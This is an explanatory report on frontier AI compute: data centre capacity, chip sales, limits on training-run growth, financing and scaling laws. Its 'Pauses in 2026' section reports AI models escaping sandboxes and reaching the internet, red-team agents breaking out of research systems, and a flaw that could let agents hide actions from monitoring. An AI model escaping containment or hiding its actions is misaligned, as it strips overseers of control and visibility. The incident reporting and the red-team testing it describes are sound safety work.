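| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 | 2.8×10^27 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 | 2.6×10^27 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 | 2.6×10^27 |
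| Horinger | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 480 | 2.8×10^26 |

New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, draws a quarter more power than Abilene but has a fifth less compute. Amazon fills its sites with its own Trainium chips, which deliver less compute per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Ranking sites by megawatts is therefore a poor substitute for ranking them by H100 equivalents (H100e).

The same conversion affects forecasts. Epoch AI expects Hyperion, a Meta site in Louisiana, to reach 3.7 million H100e by January 2028. Its projected IT power is 1,632 megawatts, so the forecast implies about 2,270 H100e per megawatt, nearly twice the figure for Colossus 2. At today's ratio, Hyperion would hold about 1.9 million. Roughly half of the forecast depends on Meta installing newer chips, which photographs of the building site cannot confirm. Epoch's June timeline had no chips running there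 before December 2026.

Forecasts of power for the next year or two are more reliable because construction is slow enough to track. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site takes 2.1 years to build. That may be slightly optimistic, since Epoch uses the earliest date by which it expects a site to have reached each milestone. At Colossus 2, SpaceX took less than 16 months to go from clearing land to 946 megawatts of IT power, but it started with an existing building. A company that has not yet broken ground on a gigawatt site will probably not finish it before the end of 2028.

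### Huawei's site at Horinger

Official Chinese totals are hard to check, but satellites can photograph individual sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* examines a campus near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia that uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips. Epoch dated the opening of each building from small visual clues, such as the coloured streaks that a moving fan leaves because the satellite's sensor records the colours at slightly different moments. Water vapour above the cooling towers in March 2026 suggested the first building was still running, while a crane over another meant it was not yet fully in use.

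By these signs, the campus grew from 42 megawatts in June 2025 to 170 megawatts in August 2026, when three buildings were operating. Epoch estimates its compute at 81,000 H100 equivalents and expects 141,000 by early 2028. The chip estimates are less certain than the power estimates because they also depend on a reported rack occupancy of about 76% for the whole district.

Horinger has about 5.5% of the compute of Colossus 2. Epoch's published comparison gives 7%, which matches its earlier estimate for Colossus 2. Horinger has nearly 14% of the power, so each megawatt at Colossus 2 supports about two and a half times as much computing. Alibaba's data centre in Zhangbei is larger than Horinger, with about 130,000 H100e on Epoch's June list. Horinger's 80 exaFLOP/s at 16 bits make up about 3% of the national total of 2,592 that the industry ministry reported for September. A 100-day run on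 the whole Horinger campus could reach a little over half the compute estimated for Grok 4.

A gigawatt site reported for Z.ai, a Chinese model developer, would have nearly six times Horinger's power capacity. The report should count as unconfirmed until someone has located the site and measured its equipment. None of Epoch's five largest current or planned sites is in China. At Horinger's density, a gigawatt would take around 18 buildings, which would be hard to miss in satellite images. The site would provide about 480,000 H100e with Horinger's chips, or about 1.2 million with Blackwell chips.

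Cost is another reason for caution. Epoch's cost model puts a gigawatt of IT power at $38 billion. Z.ai spent $216 million on computing for research and development in the year to June 2025, according to its listing documents, as reported in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). That is about 1/175 of the cost of a gigawatt. If the site exists, another company has probably paid for most of it.

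### Estimating the world's chips from sales

Satellite surveys miss small and unreported sites. For a world total, Epoch counts the chips as their makers sell them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales data starts with NVIDIA, which reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter. Epoch splits this revenue among chip generations, using remarks the company makes to investors, and divides each part by an estimated average price:

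chips sold = revenue from a generation ÷ average price per chip

The main weakness of estimating chip numbers from revenue is uncertainty about prices, because NVIDIA sells some chips alone and others in complete servers, and large customers get discounts. Epoch estimates that an H100 or H200 sold for $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024. Sales figures that Jensen Huang disclosed for the period up to October 2025, excluding China, provide a check. He said NVIDIA had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation, for $100 billion, and 6 million Blackwells. The Blackwell figure counted the two pieces of silicon in each GPU separately, so it meant 3 million GPUs.

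Epoch's model estimated 4.3 million of the older chips, 7% too many, and 2.54 million Blackwells, 15% too few. These errors partly cancel, so the modelled total is about 10.7 million H100 equivalents, 7% below the disclosed total of about 11.6 million. That is a good result, although it tests the model only on the company with the best disclosures.

Epoch AI estimates how many TPUs Google buys by dividing its estimated payments to Broadcom, which helps design the chips and arranges their manufacture, by an estimated price per chip. That price is based on the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin. Epoch's numbers for Amazon rely mainly on one company disclosure, and those for Huawei on outside analysts. All these estimates could be much less accurate than those for NVIDIA, and they matter more as Google grows. Epoch estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter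 of 2026, with a total capacity of 2 million H100e, double the capacity shipped in the previous quarter.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100e in January 2026. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, as it has recently, it will reach roughly 35 to 40 million by the end of 2026, and Colossus 2 will hold about 4% of it. The records begin in 2022 for NVIDIA and later for other companies, but so much of the capacity is new that leaving out older chips hardly affects the total. Some chips that have been sold may not be running yet. Epoch assumes a delay of one quarter between sale and use, which may be too short if a buyer is still waiting for power.

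The computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year while sales grow 2.5-fold, the share of new capacity it needs doubles each year, unless runs also get longer.

The sales total also shows how much the satellite survey has missed. Epoch estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI capacity, with a 90% interval from 30 to 79%. The two counts are not fully separate, because Epoch's figures for xAI's chips come from its study of xAI's data centres. Epoch has to leave such figures out when it uses chip ownership to guess what a building contains. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also recommends satellite images as independent verification for future AI agreements, but its author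 worked on Epoch's project and built on its data. So nearly all of the public evidence on individual sites depends on one organisation's judgement.

### Why a site is not a run

If SpaceX gave all of Colossus 2 to one training run at 40% utilisation for 100 days, the arithmetic would be:

1.475×10^6 chips × 9.89×10^14 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64×10^6 seconds ≈ 5×10^27 FLOP

This is ten times the estimate for Grok 4. It also almost exactly matches the training compute expected in early December 2026 if growth were fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025. If the estimate of the site's capacity is off by up to a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the run would use between 3.6×10^27 and 7.1×10^27 FLOP. Training at 8 bits with the same utilisation would double the total.

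The close match with the trend is partly due to timing. A 100-day run that finished in early December would have started in late August, when Epoch's estimate for the site was 1.1 million H100e, enough for 3.8×10^27 FLOP. A run that started in December would finish in March 2027, when the trend would be at about 7×10^27 FLOP. The site is therefore large enough to keep roughly to the trend, but only if nearly all of it is used to train one model.

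There is little sign that a data centre's full capacity goes to a single training run. Epoch lists Anthropic and Cursor, a maker of programming tools, as users of Colossus 2 alongside SpaceX's own AI division. Data centres in Epoch's database also typically draw only 60 to 80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance.

Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company machine usually had about ten times the speed that the largest training runs of the time needed, assuming 40% utilisation. xAI may have come much closer to using a whole site, since Epoch's estimate of Grok 4's training compute is about half of what Colossus 1 could have done in 100 days.

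OpenAI's 2024 spending suggests that final training runs account for a small share of a developer's research and development computing. According to Epoch AI, documents seen by journalists put the company's spending at $3 billion for training and $1.8 billion for inference. They also listed $1 billion a year for research computing whose cost OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch assumed two years and counted $2 billion, which brought research and development to $5 billion. It estimated that the final runs behind the models OpenAI released or announced up to March 2025 cost about $500 million, or 9.6% of that total. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

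GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of the $500 million. Epoch assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour, and the middle of those ranges gives about $400 million. At 40% utilisation, those chip counts and durations imply 1.2 to 5.6×10^26 FLOP, well above the 6.4×10^25 Epoch inferred from GPT-4.5's benchmark scores. The higher figures fit better with the tenfold jump over GPT-4 that OpenAI's chief system architect described. Spreading the run over several clusters may have lowered utilisation, but even with the fewest chips and the shortest run, it would have to be about 21% to match the benchmark estimate.

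The OpenAI split is based on investor documents from September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter of the year, and on Epoch's interpretation of the research item. Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese companies. Final runs accounted for 12.3% of spending on research and development computing at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, or about 12% if the cost of training MiniMax's video models is excluded. Because all these figures measure spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle longer than final runs do, final runs probably made up a somewhat larger share of the operations performed.

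OpenAI's final training runs took about 7% of its total computing budget, which includes inference. A developer that split Colossus 2's computing the same way for a full year would put about 1.3×10^27 FLOP into final runs, divided among all its released models. That is a quarter of what the whole site could put into one model in 100 days. Some developers may well devote a much larger share to a run they consider important. Developers can also use several sites for one run, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, so the largest site does not set a firm limit on the largest model.

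## Engineering and financial studies of how far training runs can grow

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, faster than the supply of AI chips or the electricity to run them. In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated that supply limits would allow a run of about 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of the decade, 400 times the estimate for Grok 4. The machines would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and the study did not try to determine whether anyone would pay for them.

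### Power, chips, data and delay

The researchers considered four constraints: electric power, chips, training data and the delay in moving data between chips. For the first three, they estimated the supply in 2030 and how much of it one run could use, then converted the result to FLOP. Most of the inputs were guesses, so they gave each a range and repeated the calculation with random draws from those ranges. They also linked some inputs, so a draw with slow progress in chips tended to have longer training runs.

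| Constraint | Available to one run in 2030 | Largest run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3×10^29 |
| Power, several regions | 2 to 45 GW | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100e | 10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
| Delay between chips | Does not apply | 3×10^30 to 10^32 |

Power was the tightest constraint. American data centres had about 40 gigawatts of capacity in 2024, and growth of 15% a year would bring that to about 90 gigawatts in 2030. The researchers expected uses other than AI to take 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. The company with the most might hold a third of that and put 80% of its share into one run, or about 8 gigawatts.

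The researchers estimated that a 2030 training run of 2×10^29 FLOP would need about 6 gigawatts. They based this on Llama 3.1 405B, whose 16,000 H100s needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute, but they expected power to rise only about 200-fold because chips would become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic would double the work per watt, and the run would last three times as long.

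The assumption that a company could put 80% of its capacity into one run is generous. OpenAI's final training runs took about 7% of its computing budget in 2024. The study's figures imply that one run could use 26% of all AI capacity in the United States. A year later, Epoch estimated that the largest runs used about 2.5% of installed capacity. The ceiling therefore applies to a developer that sets aside nearly everything else for several months.

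The researchers expected two late stages of manufacturing to limit chip production: advanced packaging, which joins the processor and its memory on a common base, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor. They assumed production would grow by 30 to 100% a year. In the middle case, one developer could gather 100 million H100e for training, enough for 9×10^29 FLOP. A run of 2×10^29 FLOP needs only about 20 million H100e, which would finish it in roughly 145 days at 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation.

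The data limit assumes the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, training compute is 0.3 times the square of the number of tokens, so ten times the data supports a hundred times the compute. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, enough for nearly 8×10^28 FLOP. To go further, developers would need images, video or text written by models. The researchers valued an image or a second of video at about 22 text tokens, but thought anything from 2 to 290 was possible, which is one reason the range in the table is so wide. A developer that trained on 200 tokens per parameter instead of 20 would use up the same text with a tenth of the compute.

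The fourth constraint is the minimum time needed to process each batch of training data, which would apply even with unlimited chips. Each batch has to pass through the model's layers one after another, forwards and then backwards, with chips exchanging results along the way. Bigger batches help only until extra tokens in the same batch stop adding much to what the model learns.

The researchers assumed batches of 60 million tokens and a delay of 120 microseconds per layer. Under these assumptions, the largest model that could finish training in nine months would have 700 trillion parameters and require 6×10^31 FLOP. Training would process about 233 million batches, at a tenth of a second each. Accounting for links between servers, which are slower than those within a server, lowered the limit to about 7×10^30 FLOP, still 35 times the study's overall result.

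### What has changed since 2024

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, put the largest run of 2030 at 10^29 FLOP, half the 2024 study's figure, and its power at about 10 gigawatts instead of 6. That is over three times as much power per FLOP. The main reason may be that the 2024 study assumed longer runs would cut the power needed to a third, while the later report projected that runs would stop lengthening. But the report got its power figure by extending a separate trend of 2.1-fold growth a year, so the match between the assumed saving and the gap in power per FLOP could be a coincidence.

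The report also gave a more pessimistic forecast for the supply of text and a more optimistic one for substitutes. If the trends it describes continue, the largest runs could use up all public human-written text before 2027. RL needs far less of this text. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, for example, is thought to have started from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and produced trillions of tokens of its own attempts. It therefore seems possible to generate more training data by using more compute, at least in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers.

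The 2024 forecasts for chips have held up well. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025, as the study predicted. The study's production assumptions, combined with a 44% annual improvement per chip, imply that new capacity would grow 1.9 to 2.9 times a year, and the measured rate since 2024 is about 2.5. If the world's stock grew at that rate from the 35 to 40 million H100e expected for the end of 2026, it would pass 500 million by the end of 2029. A fifth of that would be 100 million, the amount the study allowed for one developer's training.

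Its forecast for single campuses now looks conservative, since Colossus 2 passed 1 gigawatt in 2026. The study estimated that H100s cost about $17 billion per gigawatt of power demand and predicted that this would halve by 2030 as chips became cheaper relative to the power they use. Jensen Huang's figure for Rubin systems is up to $40 billion per gigawatt. The two prices don't cover quite the same equipment, but the cost per gigawatt has risen rather than fallen, which makes money a larger constraint than the study predicted.

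### When the trend reaches the ceiling

The time it takes to grow from Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP to 2×10^29 at a fivefold annual rate is:

ln(400) ÷ ln(5) ≈ 3.7 years

If the trend continues from Grok 4's release in July 2025, it would reach the ceiling in early 2029, or between November 2028 and November 2029 given the 90% interval for the growth rate. Uncertainty about power shifts the date more, since the trend would reach the bottom of the study's range for several regions, 2×10^28 FLOP, in autumn 2027 and the top in autumn 2030.

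In 2024 Epoch AI concluded that growth could continue to 2030. Its study assumed that the largest training run, then 5×10^25 FLOP, would grow fourfold a year, reaching 2×10^29 FLOP after six years. Runs then grew faster than that. At the study's rate, the largest run in mid-2025 would have used about 2×10^26 FLOP, but Grok 4 probably used more than twice as much. If the trend of fivefold annual growth continued, the largest run would use about 7×10^29 FLOP by January 2030.

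The ceiling also rises over time, because the 2×10^29 figure is for the end of the decade and less power and fewer chips will be available before then. At the study's annual growth rates of 1.47 times for AI power and 1.28 times for chip efficiency, the ceiling would rise about 1.9-fold a year, and the two lines would cross in autumn 2028, about half a year sooner.

### Why very long runs are wasteful

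A longer run gets more computation from the same chips, but the developer must choose a method and a set of chips near the start. A competitor that starts later can use better methods and chips, and may finish with a better model.

Suppose the release date is fixed and that improvements in methods and chips multiply what a dollar of training achieves by g each year. A run of L years has to start L years before the release, so its result is proportional to:

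L ÷ g^L

This is greatest when L = 1 ÷ ln(g). Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year, so g is about 4.05 and the best run length is 8.6 months (90% interval 6.1 to 14.2). Including growth in training budgets would favour shorter runs, but the estimate leaves it out because a developer can add newly bought chips to a run already under way.

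Training for longer than nine months achieves less, but the curve is rather flat near its peak, so a developer that overshoots by a few months loses little. By the same formula, a one-year run achieves 94% as much as the best run, and a 17-month run achieves about 74%.

Among the largest language models since 2020, training time has grown 1.4-fold a year, and at that rate it would reach the limit around May 2027. The estimate has a wide interval, from August 2025 to September 2029, because only 38 models had a known training time. If runs stopped getting longer and clusters didn't grow faster, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. If that slowdown began in May 2027, compute would reach 2×10^29 FLOP in autumn 2029 instead of early that year.

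Training runs may already have stopped getting longer. Epoch AI cites recent reports that frontier runs have settled at around two months. By the formula above, a two-month run achieves half as much as a run of the best length, so developers presumably have other reasons to finish early, such as a competitor's release or the need to use the cluster for something else. If the reports are right, a developer willing to wait could get about four times as many FLOP from the machines it already has.

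### Larger projects take longer to start

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, argues that compute growth will slow because investors want to see results before they commit more money. They might pay for ten times more compute, wait until the resulting model is on sale and then decide on the next tenfold increase. Larger projects take longer to go from planning to release, so investors make these decisions less often as projects grow.

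| Developer's investment in compute | What it has to do | Lead time, years |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | 0.5 |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 |
| $10 to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 |
| $30 billion | Have a chip factory upgraded | 2 |
| $300 billion | Have a new chip factory built | 4 to 5 |

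On this estimate, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, though one of the study's caveats gives a figure of eight months, or possibly four. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was expanding it 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but growing lead times would delay this until around 2035.

According to Epoch AI, a developer can build gas or solar plants in under two years, but new American power plants waited about five years on average for a grid connection. Transmission lines take about ten years to complete, and transformers can take two years to arrive. Some developers therefore generate electricity on site. The United States once added about 25 gigawatts of gas capacity a year for a decade, so there is precedent for adding as much power as a single run needs, but getting it to one place quickly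 is harder.

There is little sign of the slowdown so far. *AI scaling*, a list of Epoch AI's findings, puts the growth in OpenAI's compute spending at threefold a year and Anthropic's at fourfold as of November 2026. The lead-time study used Meta's Hyperion site as an example of a long project, with completion in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch now expects the site to have over 1.6 gigawatts of IT power by January 2028. One year is a short test, because work on the sites that opened in 2026 began earlier. Still, investors have evidently been willing to fund further expansion before seeing returns on what they had already funded.

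The argument also applies more directly to a developer's total compute than to its largest run. According to the study, training runs could keep growing fivefold for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share of that total. A run of 2×10^29 FLOP would leave less room for such a shift. It belongs near the bottom row of the table, where a chipmaker needs four or five years' notice. To have the chips by early 2029, the developer would have had to order them in 2024 or 2025, unless chipmakers expanded without waiting for orders.

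### Training one model at several sites

A developer that can't get 6 gigawatts of power at one site can split a training run across several. Each site holds a copy of the model and processes part of every batch. At the end of the batch, the sites exchange gradients, which indicate how each parameter should change, and apply the same update to every copy. The sites have to communicate only once per batch, whereas chips that share a layer communicate many times during each batch.

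Distance alone does little to limit the size of a training run. Epoch AI imagined American data centres on an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre, which light takes about 55 milliseconds to travel. Each update needs two trips, or 110 milliseconds, so a 300-day run would have time for about 240 million updates. At 60 million tokens per update, the run could process 1.4×10^16 tokens. By the Chinchilla ratio, this is enough for 6×10^31 FLOP, far above the limits set by power and chips.

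The capacity of the links matters more. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, the exchange takes:

2 × 16×10^12 parameters × 8 bits ÷ 51.2×10^12 bits per second ≈ 5 seconds

One high-end network switch in 2024 had a capacity of 51.2 terabits per second. At that bandwidth, with 5 seconds per update, a 300-day run could reach only 3×10^28 FLOP, well short of the ceiling. But a developer can install many switches and fibres side by side, as Google had already done in its network. The researchers expected links of 4 to 20 petabits per second by 2030, roughly 80 to 400 times the capacity of that switch. They estimated the largest run such links would allow at 3×10^29 to 2×10^31 FLOP, and the extra fibre would cost little compared with the chips.

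Besides GPT-4.5, large models already trained this way include Gemini Ultra, for which Google reported using several data centres, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Epoch AI lists as trained across more than one cluster. These cases show that the method works in commercial practice, but it is unclear how far apart Gemini Ultra's data centres were. A run of 2×10^29 FLOP would also use about 3,000 times as much compute as Epoch's benchmark-based estimate for GPT-4.5.

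The growth of reinforcement learning should make it easier to split training across distant sites. A site with a recent copy of the model can generate attempts and send them back as text, which is tiny compared with a full set of gradients. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* divides AI's power use roughly equally among training, experiments and inference, and inference is easy to spread across many sites. A developer therefore needs close links for only part of its capacity.

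### When the leading developers run out of room

Frontier developers have been able to increase their compute faster than the AI industry as a whole because they started with a small share of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents and Anthropic probably had over 1 million, out of about 16 million running worldwide. OpenAI's compute had grown about fourfold a year, while the world's stock had tripled in 2025.

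The study gives a deliberately simple illustration. If the two companies start with 20% and grow fourfold a year while the world grows threefold, their share is multiplied by 4/3 each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The developer's share of computing capacity doubles from 20% to 40% in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% in five. Soon after that, the developer has no more capacity to take from other users and can grow only as fast as the industry. If several other frontier developers grow just as fast, it reaches that limit sooner.

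The result depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which new capacity has been growing, the same formula would bring the two companies to 100% of it in 3.4 years (spring 2029) instead of 5.6 (summer 2031). Neither date is a forecast, because Google, Meta and Chinese companies will keep their own machines. But the calculation suggests that the two companies could run out of room to increase their share at about the same time as the trend in training compute reaches the 2024 ceiling.

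A training run also has room to grow within its developer's own fleet. Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs in 2025 used 2.5% of installed capacity. If the largest runs grow four to five times a year while total capacity grows 2.3 times, one run would use 26% by 2028 or 2029. The 2024 study treated that share as the most a single run could use.

Training competes for chips with inference, the running of models for customers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens seems to be growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold, although the two are hard to compare. *AI in 2030* had argued that inference would not crowd out training. As a rough rule, ten times more training compute lets a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the inference compute. A developer that uses 100 units of compute for inference and 1 for training could get the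 same result with 10 of each, cutting the total from 101 to 20. In the long run, this is a good reason to keep training larger models, but it doesn't free any chips in the months before the new model is ready.

#### What it would cost to keep growing

Once the leading developers could no longer grow faster than the rest of the industry, fourfold annual growth in their training runs would require the whole industry's computing power to grow fourfold each year. Chips give about 30% more computing power per dollar each year, so annual spending would have to roughly triple. Epoch AI says more cautiously that it would have to more than double. Tripling each year from $1 trillion in 2027, almost 1% of the world's annual output, would bring spending to $9 trillion in 2029. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their investment by about 70% a year. The study concludes that growth could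 continue at the old rate only if AI had begun to speed up the economy dramatically.

If growth did slow, progress would continue, because even with constant spending the stock of chips would keep growing for years, new chips would be better than old ones, and developers could train new models with the same compute. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on an internet forum, forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. Applied to the trend of fivefold growth a year, that means about 1.5- to 1.7-fold growth a year.

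#### Borrowing against future revenue

In the headroom argument, money is a likely limit after 2027. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines whether it is already a limit. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American infrastructure, although its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. By August 2026 there was nearly $50 billion of traceable debt behind the plan. Lenders had agreed to much of it before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026.

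About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for over 1 gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the racks, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the lenders from the lease payments. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, can take over the lease or have the racks sold. Broadcom then covers any remaining shortfall on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

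The other $4.5 billion has no such protection, and its lenders receive 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected part. Broadcom's promise accounts for only part of that difference, because the protected lenders are also repaid first. Some investors were still willing to lend billions without the promise, relying on Anthropic's payments and the resale value of the chips.

Another $15.2 billion is for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of IT capacity. The cloud company Fluidstack rents them for Anthropic's use, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. The lenders provided the money before construction, which is some evidence that investors don't always wait for results.

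The study concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, which seems right for projects of this size. At these prices, a gigawatt of chips and buildings costs at most about $45 billion, so the 6 to 10 gigawatts that Epoch's two feasibility studies project for the largest run of 2030 would cost $270 to $450 billion, five to nine times as much as Anthropic's plan.

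It is less clear whether suppliers can keep guaranteeing such loans as the amounts grow. Broadcom and its partners want to finance over 20 gigawatts of capacity through 2028. If Broadcom backed all of it on the same terms, its exposure could approach $580 billion before repayments. The lenders and Broadcom would also rely on the same few AI developers, so one disappointing year could affect all the deals at once.

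Easier borrowing does not remove the limit on how far training runs can grow, either. A loan lets Anthropic outbid other buyers for chips, but the world's supply increases only when chipmakers build more factories. Until they do, cheap credit means the leading developers reach that limit sooner.

### Pauses in 2026

Developers can also stop a run for reasons other than supply. On 18 August 2026, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra*, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (RL) for models it was preparing to release and a hold on its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic reported at the end of August that it had paused its riskier RL environments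 for several weeks.

In September another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems during the pause. The agents found software flaws that let them leave their sandboxes, move between machines and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed RL on 1 October.

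These interruptions, of two weeks and 11 days, lasted 25 days in total. Compute growing fivefold a year rises by about 12% in that time, which is much less than the margin of error in any estimate of a frontier run. A six-month stop would matter much more, since compute more than doubles over that period.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they reported in October.

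By December, OpenAI had been training frontier models again for two months. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists mid-November tests of GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, so both companies had newer models by then. Some of the training may have happened before the pauses.

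## Experiments and comparisons that measure what more compute buys

A run of 2×10^29 FLOP would use 400 times as much compute as Grok 4, but that ratio alone doesn't show how much better the new model would be. The cleanest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train many models with the same method, varying only model size and the amount of training data.

Most of these experiments measure loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. For each token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and researchers average it over a large sample. At a loss of 2, the model typically gives the right token a probability of e^−2, or 13.5%.

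### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. With the best model size for each budget, the loss followed a power law:

L(C) = (C_c ÷ C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is training compute and C_c is a constant that depends on the text and how it is split into tokens. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. Varying the ratio of the model's width to its depth 40-fold changed the loss by only a few percent, which is one reason total compute is a useful summary of a training run.

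Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They found that model size and the number of tokens should instead grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They attributed the disagreement partly to the small size of the earlier models and partly to Kaplan and colleagues' use of the same learning rate schedule for every model. The learning rate sets how far each training step adjusts the parameters, and developers usually lower it gradually over a run.

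DeepMind tested the new advice by training Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as its earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula to the losses of their models:

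L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because no model can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training data. Their sum is the reducible loss. A and B set the size of these two terms, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

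The published values were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 |

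The original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but DeepMind's two other methods supported about 20, the ratio it had used to train Chinchilla. The fit's margins of error were also so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs. One of the DeepMind researchers later explained that their fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made it stop too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published formula even less accurate. The corrected fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, so the practical advice still holds. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that a dispute over how DeepMind had counted parameters doesn't change that advice either.

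### What ten times the compute does to the loss

A developer with a budget of C = 6ND can choose the N and D that minimise the formula. Both penalties then shrink at the same rate as the budget grows:

reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the 2022 values, the exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 ÷ 0.62, or about 0.154. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.154, or 0.70, and a hundred times the compute multiplies it by 0.49. The exponent depends on the data and on how the text is split into tokens. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured an exponent of only 0.093 in small modern transformers, within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that they cite from another study.

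| Fit | Exponent | Cut in reducible loss, 10× compute | 100× compute | 400× compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.154 | 30% | 51% | 60% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.178 | 34% | 56% | 66% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 0.093 | 19% | 35% | 43% |

The last column, which covers the step from Grok 4 to 2×10^29 FLOP, is a long extrapolation. The largest runs DeepMind compared, Gopher and Chinchilla, took only about 6×10^23 FLOP each, roughly 1/800 of the estimate for Grok 4. DeepMind noticed a slight curve in its results at the largest budgets. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, warns that scaling laws are local fits whose slopes can change from one range to another.

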